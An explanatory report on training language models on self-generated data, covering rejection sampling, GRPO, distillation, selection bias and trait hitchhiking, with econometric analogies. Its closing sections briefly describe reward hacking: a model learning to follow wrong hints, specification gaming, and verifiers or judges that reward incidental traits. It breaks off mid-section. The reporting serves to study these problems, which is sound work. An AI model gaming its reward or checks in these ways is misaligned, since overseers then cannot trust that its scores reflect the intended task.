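# Self-generated training data and the identification of what a model has learned

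## How models are trained on their own outputs

Self-generated training data are texts that developers use to train a language model and that the same model, or a closely related one, wrote. For example, a developer might have a model attempt a hundred thousand mathematics problems, keep the attempts that reach the right answer, and train the same model on those. A model behaves differently after such training. The rest of this report is about which part of the procedure caused the change, and whether the model learned the task its developers had in mind or something that merely correlated with it in the data. These questions are hard even when people write the training text, and harder here because the data already depend on what the model tended to produce.

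### Next tokens, demonstrations and rewards

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given all the text so far. Multiplying these along a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens in a huge body of text more probable. Researchers call the model a *policy*, written π, when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this view to survey the later training stages, since each stage then amounts to a change in the same distribution over responses.

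Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining objective and applies it to prompts paired with good responses. Developers usually mask the prompts so that the model is trained only on the response tokens. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 2* of his post-training course that about ten thousand human-written examples could once produce a state-of-the-art model. Large synthetic datasets, in which strong models write the responses, now work best.

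Reinforcement learning needs no example responses. The model writes its own complete responses, known as *rollouts*. Each rollout gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The score may come from a *verifier*, an automatic check such as an answer key or a test suite; a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two responses people would prefer; or a *judge*, a language model that grades or ranks models' responses.

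A score means little until one knows what the model usually achieves on that prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets at this by comparison. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and each response i with score rᵢ receives an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose one of four responses is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The full objective also limits the size of each update and, in the original version, penalises drift from a reference model. If all four responses are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them. In *Olmo 3*, the report on a fully open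 model family from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) drop such groups. They also leave out the division by the standard deviation, because it gives too much weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves.

When the score depends only on the outcome, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. An odd turn of phrase in a correct solution therefore becomes more probable along with the step that solved the problem. If the phrase is equally common in right and wrong responses, the increases and decreases in its probability should roughly cancel over many samples. If it is more common in right responses, for whatever reason, its probability tends to rise.

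### One loop and five versions of it

Most training on generated text repeats a single cycle. A *generator*, the model that writes the training data, samples one or more responses to a prompt. A *filter*, any rule that decides which samples to keep, removes some of them, or a scoring rule assigns a number to each. The training algorithm then updates the weights of the *learner*, and the cycle repeats with the same generator or a new one. In self-training, the generator and the learner are the same model or copies of it.

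*DeepSeekMath* fits several training methods into one formula. For each token in the data, the formula takes the change in the weights that would make that token more probable and multiplies it by a coefficient. The update is the sum of these changes. Fine-tuning sets the coefficient to 1 for every token. Rejection sampling sets it to 1 for tokens in accepted responses and 0 for the rest, and GRPO uses the advantage, which can be negative. The methods otherwise differ only in where their data and scores come from.

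| Version | Who writes | Who selects or scores | How often the loop runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Usually the learner, before the update | A verifier or reward model | Once, or a few rounds |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | The current learner | An answer key, test suite or similar check | Hundreds or thousands of updates |
| Synthetic preference pairs | The learner or other models, two responses per prompt | A judge, or a rule about which model wrote what | Often once |
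| Self-play | Copies of the learner in different roles | The outcome of the game, or a verifier | Continually, as the copies change |
| Iterated distillation | A teacher, or the learner under a teacher's scoring | The teacher | Once per generation of teachers |

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to train a model on its own outputs. In Lambert's outline, the model writes ten to thirty or more responses per prompt, a reward model scores them, and the model is then trained on the best ones with ordinary fine-tuning. Selecting for response quality can also change the mix of prompts. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, keeping the best response to each prompt leaves all five prompts in the data, but keeping the five best responses overall includes one prompt twice and drops another, which tilts the data towards easy prompts.

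Reinforcement learning with a verifier draws new rollouts as the policy changes. Samples from the current policy are called *on-policy* data. In large systems, the rollouts are often slightly stale. For example, NVIDIA, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), allowed rollouts one or two updates old when training its specialist models for agentic work and reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* reports a test of whether freshness matters. DeepSeek fine-tuned a small model on its own correct answers, sampled either from the initial model or from the model as it changed. The two runs performed similarly early on, but the one with fresh samples later did clearly better. Both used the same filter and update rule, so the gap came from how the samples were drawn.

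A synthetic preference pair consists of a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. An algorithm such as direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B write the chosen responses and the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B write the rejected ones, so nobody had to judge which response in a pair was better. Further fine-tuning on the larger model's responses alone made their model worse, whereas training on the pairs raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7 per cent. The model evidently learned something useful from the contrast between the two Qwen models, which includes every consistent difference between them, not just reasoning quality.

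In self-play, copies of a model take different roles, such as opponents in a game or a problem setter and a solver. Each copy's behaviour creates the situations in which the other trains. NVIDIA used a related but milder method in the chat training of an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, comparing the model's responses with one another. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, the company instead compared the model's responses with a fixed response from an outside model, Gemma 4 31B.

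*Distillation* trains a learner to imitate the outputs of a generator, here usually called the teacher. It becomes iterated when the learner, or a specialist trained from it, becomes a teacher in the next round. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the response and the teacher only supplies probabilities. NVIDIA weights each token by log p(teacher) − log p(learner). A token to which the teacher gives probability 0.6 and the learner 0.3 gets a weight of +0.69, and one at 0.1 against 0.3 gets −1.10. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* that this signal ignores whether the response as a whole is correct. It pulls the learner towards the teacher's habits, good or bad. Many rounds can also reduce variety or accuracy, a problem called model collapse.

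### How common these methods are

These methods are now standard among developers who publish their recipes, and most recipes use several in sequence. Lin and colleagues call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and on-policy distillation two "widely adopted paradigms". *Olmo 3* has the best documented recipe. Fine-tuning used about 2.3 million prompts, and two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the reasoning and answers for much of the material. For one large set of programming problems, the team sampled up to 16 responses per prompt and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. Preference training on 200,000 prompts came next, followed by reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000. The reinforcement learning used verifiers for mathematics, code and instruction-following, and a judge for general chat.

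The reports of 2026 add distillation from related models. The final stage in *GLM-5* (2026) uses checkpoints from the model's earlier stages as teachers to recover skills that later training had eroded. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) first trains separate specialists with fine-tuning and GRPO, then distils more than ten teachers into one student on the student's own rollouts. On tasks where responses are hard to check, the network that writes them also grades them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) both describe pipelines with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, the latter for a model meant to run on personal devices.

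Nemotron 3.5 Super learned from other developers' models and from specialized versions of itself. Kimi K3 generated its reasoning data for mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro for proofs, and GLM-5.2 for competitive programming. NVIDIA then applied reinforcement learning with 16 rollouts per prompt, took the checkpoint after 120 steps, trained several specialists from it, and distilled them back into that same checkpoint. DeepSeek V4 Pro was itself distilled from specialists, so some of the text that shaped Nemotron 3.5 Super is several generations of models removed from any human author.

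Most of these developers release their models' weights. Their reports don't show how much generated text other companies use to train closed models.

### Cause, content and transfer

The question of what training did to a model can mean any of three things, and evidence that answers it in one sense may not answer it in the others.

One target is the **cause** of a change, meaning whether the change would have happened without a particular filter, generator or reward. The change can be in any *trait*, or measurable tendency of a model, such as the mentions of goblins that began appearing in the answers of OpenAI's models. Possible causes can easily change together, as an example from NVIDIA's report shows. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was the main reasoning teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra, performance levelled off after about one pass through the data. With Kimi K3 as the main teacher for Nemotron 3.5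 Super, it kept improving over several passes. NVIDIA hypothesizes that a smaller student takes longer to absorb Kimi K3's denser reasoning. That may well be right, but the teacher and the student changed at the same time, so the comparison cannot show how much of the effect came from each.

Another target is the **content** of what the model learned. The *intended signal* is the information developers want training to convey, such as which answers are correct. Higher scores don't establish that the model learned the intended signal. Ettinger and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, and the model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. They interpreted the gains across several benchmarks as a sign of better reasoning. But the training prompts included constraints from the training portion of IFBench, so part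 of the IFBench gain could reflect practice with one style of instruction. The same extra training lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, by about five points.

The last target is **transfer**, how the change will carry over to new situations. NVIDIA tested a stage of extra training on software-engineering data by giving identical fine-tuning to a model that had gone through the stage and to one that had not. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, the model with the extra stage scored 71.9 per cent and the other 71.3, a difference within the noise. Both were run in the company's usual harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. In a different harness, Codex, the scores were 61.8 and 48.4, so testing only in the usual harness would have missed the stage's effect on these tasks. Because the fine-tuning was the same, the experiment is strong evidence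 that the stage as a whole caused the difference. The obvious candidate within the stage is the tenth of its data that consisted of recorded agent work in many different harnesses, but this comparison does not isolate its effect.

*Identification* is the question of whether one explanation could be distinguished from its rivals with unlimited data of the available kind. More data of the same kind will fix a noisy estimate, but not a failure of identification. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a clear example from reward models. In the standard model of preferences, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores. That probability is about 0.73 whether A scores 2 and B scores 1 or A scores 102 and B scores 101, so no number of comparisons could show which pair of scores is the true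 one. This does no harm here, because anyone who uses the scores to rank responses needs only the difference.

Ambiguity about what a model has learned is harmful when the competing explanations agree on the training data but predict different behavior elsewhere. For example, a model might train on multiple-choice questions in which the correct option is always the longest, and afterward answer every such question correctly. It may have learned to work out the answer or to pick the longest option, and both explanations predict the same answers to these questions. One batch of questions in which the correct option is not the longest would distinguish them. A developer who draws questions from the model's own output and keeps only those that resemble the earlier ones may never see such a batch.

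## Why samples drawn from the model make causes hard to separate

A model that trains on its own unselected samples should, on average, not change. If it opens 80 per cent of its solutions with the word "First", then about 80 per cent of the solutions in its training data also open that way, and imitating them leaves that rate unchanged. A systematic change must come from something that makes the training data differ from what the model would ordinarily write. Several things do this, and some are so mundane that developers may not think of them as a signal.

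### The score identity

Fine-tuning moves the model's weights in whatever direction raises the log-probability of the training responses. For a single response y to a prompt x, that direction is the gradient g(y) = ∇ log π(y | x). Statisticians call g the *score*, a name unrelated to the scores that verifiers and judges hand out. Averaged over responses that the policy itself wrote, it vanishes:

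E[g(y)] = Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

The second step uses the fact that the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. The last step holds because the probabilities of all responses add up to one for any weights.

Now give each response a weight w(y), such as a reward, or a 1 for "accepted" and a 0 for "rejected". The average update becomes

E[w g] = Cov(w, g) + E[w] E[g] = Cov(w, g).

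The expected update is the covariance between the weight and the gradient, or how much they vary together. Giving every response a reward of 1 therefore produces an expected update of zero, and adding 10 to every reward does not change the expected update. It is also zero when developers draw the rewards at random without looking at the responses, so the gains researchers have reported under random rewards need some other explanation.

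Suppose that a single adjustable parameter, the log-odds, determines whether a solution opens with "First" (probability p = 0.8) or with "Let". The gradient is then 1 − p = 0.2 for a "First" solution and −p = −0.8 for a "Let" solution. On average, the frequent small pushes toward "First" cancel the rarer large pushes toward "Let", since 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If training uses only the solutions that a verifier accepts, and it accepts 60 per cent of the "First" solutions and 50 per cent of the others, the average update is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.016, and "First" becomes more common.

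That update depends on the ten-point gap in acceptance, not on the reason for it. The opening word comes from a random draw, so something that follows from it must make acceptance more likely, perhaps sounder reasoning or a layout that the answer checker reads more reliably. Habits that appear later in a response are harder to interpret, because earlier text may have produced both the habit and the right answer.

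### What breaks the zero

In the example, the average push from plain fine-tuning on any set of solutions is q − p, where q is the share of "First" solutions in the set and p is their share among solutions the model writes by itself. This formula makes it easy to compare the ways a training set can depart from the policy.

| What happens to the samples | Share opening with "First" | Average push |
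|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0 |
| The verifier above removes rejected solutions | 0.83 | +0.03 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 0.94 | +0.14 |
| Sampling at temperature 2 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| A set of ten happens to contain nine | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| An instruction present only during generation raises the share to 95 per cent | 0.95 | +0.15 |

Filters and rewards are meant to make the average update nonzero. *Temperature*, a setting that makes sampling more or less predictable, can also do this, though it is usually set for other reasons. Sampling software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before drawing each token, so a temperature of 0.5 raises the odds of "First" from 4:1 to 16:1. Fine-tuning on all the resulting solutions, without any filter, then makes the model more likely to produce "First". Rules that discard unlikely tokens during sampling have a similar effect.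 Dividing each response's update by its length can too, because the update's weight then depends on length.

A surplus of "First" in a set of ten solutions is due to chance. If the model takes one small step and then writes ten new solutions, these surpluses tend to cancel out. Several passes over the same ten instead pull the model towards using "First" 90 per cent of the time, and after the first update the ten are no longer samples from the current policy. Rare responses are affected most, because a response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from about 99 per cent of sets of ten. The slightly stale rollouts that NVIDIA allowed for Nemotron 3.5 Super also depart from the identity, but less.

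Developers sometimes deliberately change the prompt between generating samples and training on them. They might generate solutions under an instruction to explain each step, then delete the instruction before training on the solutions. The model learns to explain each step without being told to, and it also learns any other changes the instruction made to its writing.

All of these can occur in one training run. If "First" rises from 80 to 90 per cent after developers sample at a low temperature, filter the results and train on them for three passes, the temperature, the filter or the repeated passes could account for the rise. Economists have long worked with data whose origins cause similar problems, and four of their ideas apply fairly directly here.

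### Selection, simultaneity, changes of policy and overlap

Wage statistics cover only people who have jobs. If people who would earn little tend to stay out of work, a regression on recorded wages gives a distorted estimate of what the whole population could earn. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Bias As A Specification Error*, treated this *sample selection* as an omitted-variable problem. The errors in the wage equation average zero in the full population, but among people with jobs their average depends on whatever drives the decision to work. A regression that omits this average can make a variable appear to affect wages when it only affects who has a job.

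A developer who studies only accepted solutions can find a correlation that is absent from the model's full output. Suppose half of a model's solutions use sound reasoning, half use a shortcut that happens to reach the right answer, and the two are independent. A filter that checks the answer keeps every solution that uses sound reasoning, the shortcut, or both. Among the kept solutions, all of those without the shortcut use sound reasoning, but only half of those with it do. The shortcut therefore appears to be associated with bad reasoning. Economists who study only employed people's wages have the same problem, but while they rarely see what people out of work would have earned, the developer can look at the rejected solutions if somebody saved them.

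*Simultaneity* arises when the same process determines both quantities one wants to relate. Haavelmo's *Structural Models and Econometrics* (2015), presented in 1954 and published posthumously, contrasts two ways to learn how price affects demand. An experimenter can set the price and record how much people buy. Someone observing a real market can't control the price, and an outside event such as news of a threat of war may move both the sellers' prices and the buyers' demand. Suppose that raising the price by one unit lowers demand by one unit. If the news shifts price and demand equally and causes half of the unpredictable variation in price, a regression that controls for the previous price gives a slope of −0.5 instead of −1, so buyers look half as sensitive to price as they are.

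An early insight in a rollout might play the same role as the war news. A model that finds the right method in its first few lines may be more likely both to write "this simplifies nicely" and to finish correctly. Reinforcement learning will then make the phrase more common even if it doesn't help the model reach the right answer. To test whether it helps, an experimenter could insert or delete the phrase at random halfway through and let the model finish, much as Haavelmo's experimenter sets the price. This test would not be enough when the same network writes and grades, as DeepSeek-V4's did on tasks that are hard to check, because the grader might give higher scores just because the phrase is there.

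Neither problem requires the relation itself to change. *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a 1976 critique by the economist Robert Lucas, dealt with relations that do change. It criticised economists who estimated how the economy had behaved under one policy and used the estimates to predict its behaviour under another. His most consequential example was inflation and output. Sellers who see the price of their own goods rise cannot tell at once whether demand for those goods has grown or all prices are rising, so they produce more only when the price is higher than they expected. If each percentage point of unexpected inflation adds 0.5 per cent to output, and people expect 2 per cent inflation, a year of 4 per cent inflation adds 1 per cent to output. Years of such data seem to show a dependable trade-off. But if the government makes 4 per cent the norm, people come to expect it and the gain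 disappears.

The old equation may have forecast very well until then, but Lucas insisted that this was no evidence for using it to compare policies. A developer might likewise find that a model's longer solutions are right more often because the extra length comes from checking. Rewarding length would change how the model produces it, since repetition is easier than checking. The analogy is imperfect because Lucas's sellers revise their plans based on expectations about the future, and a training algorithm has none. But the algorithm reinforces whatever raises the reward, which can break an old correlation just as thoroughly.

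*Overlap* means that every case one wants to draw conclusions about has some chance of appearing in the sample. Medical researchers need to know how likely each patient was to receive a treatment. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that this likelihood is mathematically the same as the probability with which a policy chose a logged action. Language-model developers can compute that probability for any response. They can estimate how a new policy would score from old samples by weighting each response by its new probability divided by its old one. A response whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1 gets a weight of 100.

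Reweighting samples from the old policy cannot correct for responses that the policy has no chance of producing. Sampling at temperature 1 gives every response a positive probability, so overlap holds in theory, but a response with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly be absent from a million samples. Sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens can reduce its probability to exactly zero.

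### A fair coin with an average of 0.375

Samples can mislead even when nobody discards any. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin that shows 0 or 1, stops if it shows 0, and tosses just once more if it shows 1. They then average the tosses.

- Half of the time the record is 0, with an average of 0.
- A quarter of the time it is 1, 0, with an average of 0.5.
- A quarter of the time it is 1, 1, with an average of 1.

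The expected average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, although every toss was fair. A lucky first toss leads to another toss, which tends to lower the average, while an unlucky first toss ends the record. Pooling the tosses from many repetitions gives 0.5 again, because the bias comes from averaging within each short record first.

In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved a general version for someone who draws repeatedly from several options and decides after each draw which to sample next. The proof assumes that a better past average never makes an option less likely to be chosen next, and that when an option is not chosen, its past results do not affect which other option is. Every option's sample average then underestimates its true mean in expectation, unless the number of draws from that option does not depend on its results.

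The simplest case has two options that return 1 with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, and 0 otherwise. The analyst draws once from each, then draws a third time from whichever returned the higher value, with ties going to the first. The bias for the first option is −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂. With μ₁ = ½ and μ₂ = 1, the bias is −0.125. This is the coin example, because the second option always returns 1 and the first therefore gets another draw only if it also returned 1.

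A developer who tests several ways of prompting a model, and sends more problems to those with the best record so far, will tend to underestimate the pass rates of all of them. Someone who retries only failures will tend to overestimate pass rates. For example, if a fair coin is tossed a second time only after a 0, the expected average is 0.625 instead of 0.5. When a pipeline decides as it goes how many attempts to give each problem, its pass rates are hard to interpret without knowing the rule it uses.

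### When the model changes the data and the data change the model

In the coin example, the sampling rule depends on the data but the coin stays the same, whereas in a training loop the source of the data also changes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Ordinary learning theory assumes that this distribution is the same for every θ.

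Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose that in one of its two conditions, the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ when the published forecast is 0.5 + θ. A forecaster who starts at θ = 0 observes 70 per cent heads and raises the forecast to match. The new forecast raises the frequency to 74 per cent, the next raises it to 74.8, and the process converges to 75. Forecast and frequency then agree, so retraining on new data changes nothing. They call such a model *performatively stable*. The latest data do not show that heads would come up only 70 per cent of the time under the original forecast.

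*Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers. The data a stable model produces give no reason to change it, and they generally don't show how a different model would do once deployed. In the coin example, a forecast of 83.3 per cent makes heads come up 76.7 per cent of the time. This forecast is visibly wrong, but its average squared error is lower than at the stable point (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error this way *steering*, as opposed to learning.

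*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest expected loss on the data that model produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm converges to stability if its average regret, its shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight, goes to zero.

In the extreme case of self-training without a filter, a policy trains on its own output. No other policy fits that output better, so every policy is a stable point, even one that writes nonsense. With a verifier, the expected update is zero whenever acceptance is uncorrelated with the gradient of a sample's log-probability. This happens when the model solves every problem, but also when the verifier accepts everything the model writes, right or wrong, so a flat training curve is compatible with either.

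The forecaster's predictions at least end up matching the frequencies they bring about. Li, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity*, study a loop in which the measurements are also wrong. In their example, a delivery platform sets bonuses for its riders and estimates from past data how well the bonuses work. Large bonuses encourage riders to press customers for good ratings, so the measured benefit exceeds the true one by an amount that grows with the square of the bonus.

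Let the true effectiveness be θ* = 0.25 and the strength of this distortion β = 0.5. If the platform keeps its bonuses at the right level, its estimate is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. If it raises the bonuses to match that estimate, the next estimate is 0.4375, and further rounds approach θ*/(1 − β) = 0.5, twice the true value. At that point the estimate matches the policy, so the platform stops adjusting. Li and colleagues call the extra error *reinforcement bias*, because the analyst's mistakes shape the data for the next analysis. In their calculations, the bias can grow when bonuses also attract future users, from 0.25 to 0.36 at the strongest such effect they report.

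The arithmetic is the same as for the forecast-sensitive coin, whose stable point is 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. In a language-model pipeline, the distorted measurement could be the score from a judge that overrates long answers, and a developer might keep resetting the target length based on the latest scores. Occasionally trying short answers would improve overlap, but the same biased judge would score them. Li and colleagues instead use an instrument, the economists' term for a source of variation in the actions that is unrelated to the measurement error.

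### Where developers have an advantage

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, described the economist as "a rather passive observer" who cannot carry out the ideal experiments that a theory calls for. Reinforcement-learning researchers, by contrast, have traditionally enjoyed what Rawat calls "simulator omnipotence", because they own the process that generates their data and can rerun it at will. Developers can also experiment in this way. They can return to an earlier checkpoint, change only the temperature or only the filter, and train again. They can randomly assign which prompts go through the filter, and they can record the rejected samples and the sampling probabilities.

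This solves much of the problem. Researchers studying the generator can use the rejected samples to undo the selection, and inserting a phrase at random can break its link with an early insight. Lucas's problem also becomes more manageable, because a developer can test a new reward by training under it from a saved checkpoint, while economists can't return an economy to an earlier state.

Developers can repeat a short run on a small model many times, but few could afford to repeat a full-scale run for every possible cause, so they have to assume that the large model would respond to a filter as the small one did. Running each condition only once is not much better, because two runs with identical settings can differ by chance.

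Two runs that start from the same checkpoint but use different filters have different policies after the first update, and by the five-hundredth they may be training on quite different solutions. Comparing the final models still measures the total effect of choosing one filter over the other from that checkpoint onward. It doesn't show how much of that effect came from the solutions the filter selected at the start and how much from the different solutions the model wrote afterwards. Feeding both runs the same recorded rollouts would hold the later data fixed, but the rollouts would no longer be samples from the policy in training, and that alone would make the score identity fail.

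Even with unlimited reruns, correctness remains unobserved. Randomisation can establish that a new reward raised the verifier's acceptance rate by ten points. But if the verifier accepts some wrong solutions, the share of correct ones may have risen by ten points, by two, or not at all, and repeating the experiment with the same verifier only makes the estimate of the acceptance rate's increase more precise. To find out, researchers have to measure correctness another way, for instance by having mathematicians read a random sample of the accepted solutions from each run.

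## Rejection sampling and what the filter did not check for

Even a perfect verifier tests only a small part of a response. An answer key can show whether the last line of a solution is right, but the model also trains on every line above it, including the choice of method and any incidental remarks. Rejection sampling is a useful case for studying what happens to these unchecked properties because the procedure is simple.

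### The algorithm and its history

In each round, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a filter removes those that fail its check, and developers fine-tune the model on the rest. The number of attempts affects which problems get into the data. If the model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, a single attempt will probably contribute nothing, but 16 attempts have a 56 per cent chance of producing at least one correct solution.

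STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) applied this loop to written reasoning in 2022. The model was given a few worked examples, wrote reasoning for a large set of questions, and trained on the attempts that reached the right answer. When it failed a question, it received the correct answer as a hint and wrote reasoning that led to it. The training data left out the hint, as though the model had reached the answer unaided. This added harder questions to the data, but the reasoning for them came from a model that had been given the answer.

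ReST (Reinforced Self-Training), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 and tested on machine translation, samples less often. The model generates one large batch of text, and several rounds of fine-tuning reuse it, each with a higher cutoff for the reward model's score. This saves computation, but the later rounds train on text from an outdated version of the model.

Rejection sampling is now usually one stage of a longer recipe. This was the case for Olmo 3's programming data, although the model that generated the data was different from the one trained on it. Researchers also use rejection sampling in experiments on unwanted side effects, including some of the experiments described below.

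### How a verbal tic spreads

Suppose a model solves problems by one of two methods, and a verifier checks only whether the final answer matches a key. The model uses method A 30 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of those solutions pass. It uses method B the rest of the time, and 40 per cent of those pass. The model also has a verbal tic, such as the word "Interestingly", which appears in 60 per cent of its A solutions and 10 per cent of its B solutions. The tic has no effect on the final answer.

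If the model learns only which method to use, its pass rate and its use of the tic within each method stay the same. Out of 1,000 solutions, 300 use method A, of which 270 pass, and 700 use method B, of which 280 pass. Method A therefore makes up 270 of the 550 accepted solutions, or 49.1 per cent, and the model uses it at that rate after training.

| | Uses method A | Pass rate | Shows the tic |
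|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 55.0% | 25.0% |
| After one round | 49.1% | 64.5% | 34.5% |
| After two rounds | 68.5% | 74.2% | 44.2% |

The pass rate has risen by 19 points, although the model is no better at either method than before. The tic's frequency has risen by the same amount, because the tic, like a passing answer, is 50 points more common with A than with B. Someone who plotted the two rates against each other would find a straight line and might well conclude, wrongly, that "Interestingly" helps the model reason.

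Biologists have a formula for this. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. Let z(y) measure the trait in response y, here 1 if the tic is present and 0 if not, and let a(y) be the probability that the filter accepts y. Write z̄ and ā for their averages over everything the model writes. A learner that reproduces the accepted solutions exactly will give each response the new probability π(y)a(y)/ā, so the average of the trait changes by

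Δz̄ = E[a z]/ā − z̄ = (E[a z] − ā z̄)/ā = Cov(a, z)/ā.

With two methods, the covariance is the product of their shares and the two gaps, 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0525. Dividing by the mean acceptance rate of 0.55 gives 0.095, the 9.5-point rise in the table. For the same gaps, the rise is much larger when few solutions pass. If the pass rates were 55 and 5 per cent, still 50 points apart, the tic would rise by 26 points in one round.

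The covariance in the score identity gave the direction in which one small update pushes the weights, while Price's version gives how far a trait moves if the learner matches the accepted solutions completely.

Deleting every accepted solution that contains the tic cancels the whole improvement in the pass rate. It leaves 108 solutions that use A and 252 that use B, so A's share of the data returns to exactly 30 per cent. The tic also stays at 25 per cent, because this learner picks up only the choice of method. Editing the word out of the accepted solutions would be better. It would preserve the gain, and a learner that also imitates wording would lose the tic.

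The same counts can also arise when the model's use of the tic need not change. Suppose that A and B are types of problem instead of methods, with 30 per cent of the problems easy and 70 per cent hard. The accepted solutions again contain the tic 34.5 per cent of the time, but only because easy problems are overrepresented among them. If, for any given problem, the tic is equally common in right and wrong solutions, a learner that matches the accepted solutions to each problem will use the tic as often as before. The covariance therefore has to be calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged. In practice the same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so a surplus of easy problems may still affect the answers to hard ones.

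### Hitchhiking traits in trained models

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness and nothing else. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, see the same thing happening in reinforcement learning, and derive a more general form of Price's equation for it:

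ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is its score in a response, and ω is the ratio of the response's probability after an update to its probability before. The average of ω is 1, so no further normalization is needed. The second term covers cases where the same text gets a different trait score after the update. It is zero for any trait measured from the text alone, since a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for a trait measured inside the network, because training may change how the network represents the trait.

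Soubki and colleagues simulated 512 prompts with 16 possible responses to each. Every response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and a trait that correlated with quality but never affected the reward. GRPO training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the training condition, and a control condition had no hints. To measure how much hints swayed the model, the researchers gave it 512 questions with two different wrong hints each and checked whether its answer changed to match. Models trained with hints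 that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other conditions, changing the hint had almost no effect after 100 training updates.

The equation's running total came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. A further test tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start mostly rose, and those that correlated negatively mostly fell. These changes levelled off after about three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving. The predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.98.

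That close fit is weak evidence about cause, because the equation is an identity and the researchers calculate ω from the model after training. Anything that changed the probabilities, including chance, therefore counts as "selection". The fit does show that a few hundred samples are enough to estimate the terms accurately. The comparison between hint accuracies is better evidence about cause, because the underlying problems were the same in every condition.

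Unlike the verbal tic, following hints helped the model succeed in training, even though it was not part of the reward rule. A guess among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, so a model that is poor at arithmetic earns more reward by following a hint that is right half the time. The trait in the simulation, like "Interestingly", accompanied success without causing it. Covariance can be positive in both cases, so a positive value is not enough to distinguish them.

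### More hacking from data without hacks

In these examples the model generates data and trains on it under the same prompt. If developers change the prompt between the two steps, as STaR did when it removed its hints, the data can shift a trait even when the filter selects against it. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) puts this effect to good use. The same researchers had demonstrated the harmful version in 2025 with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

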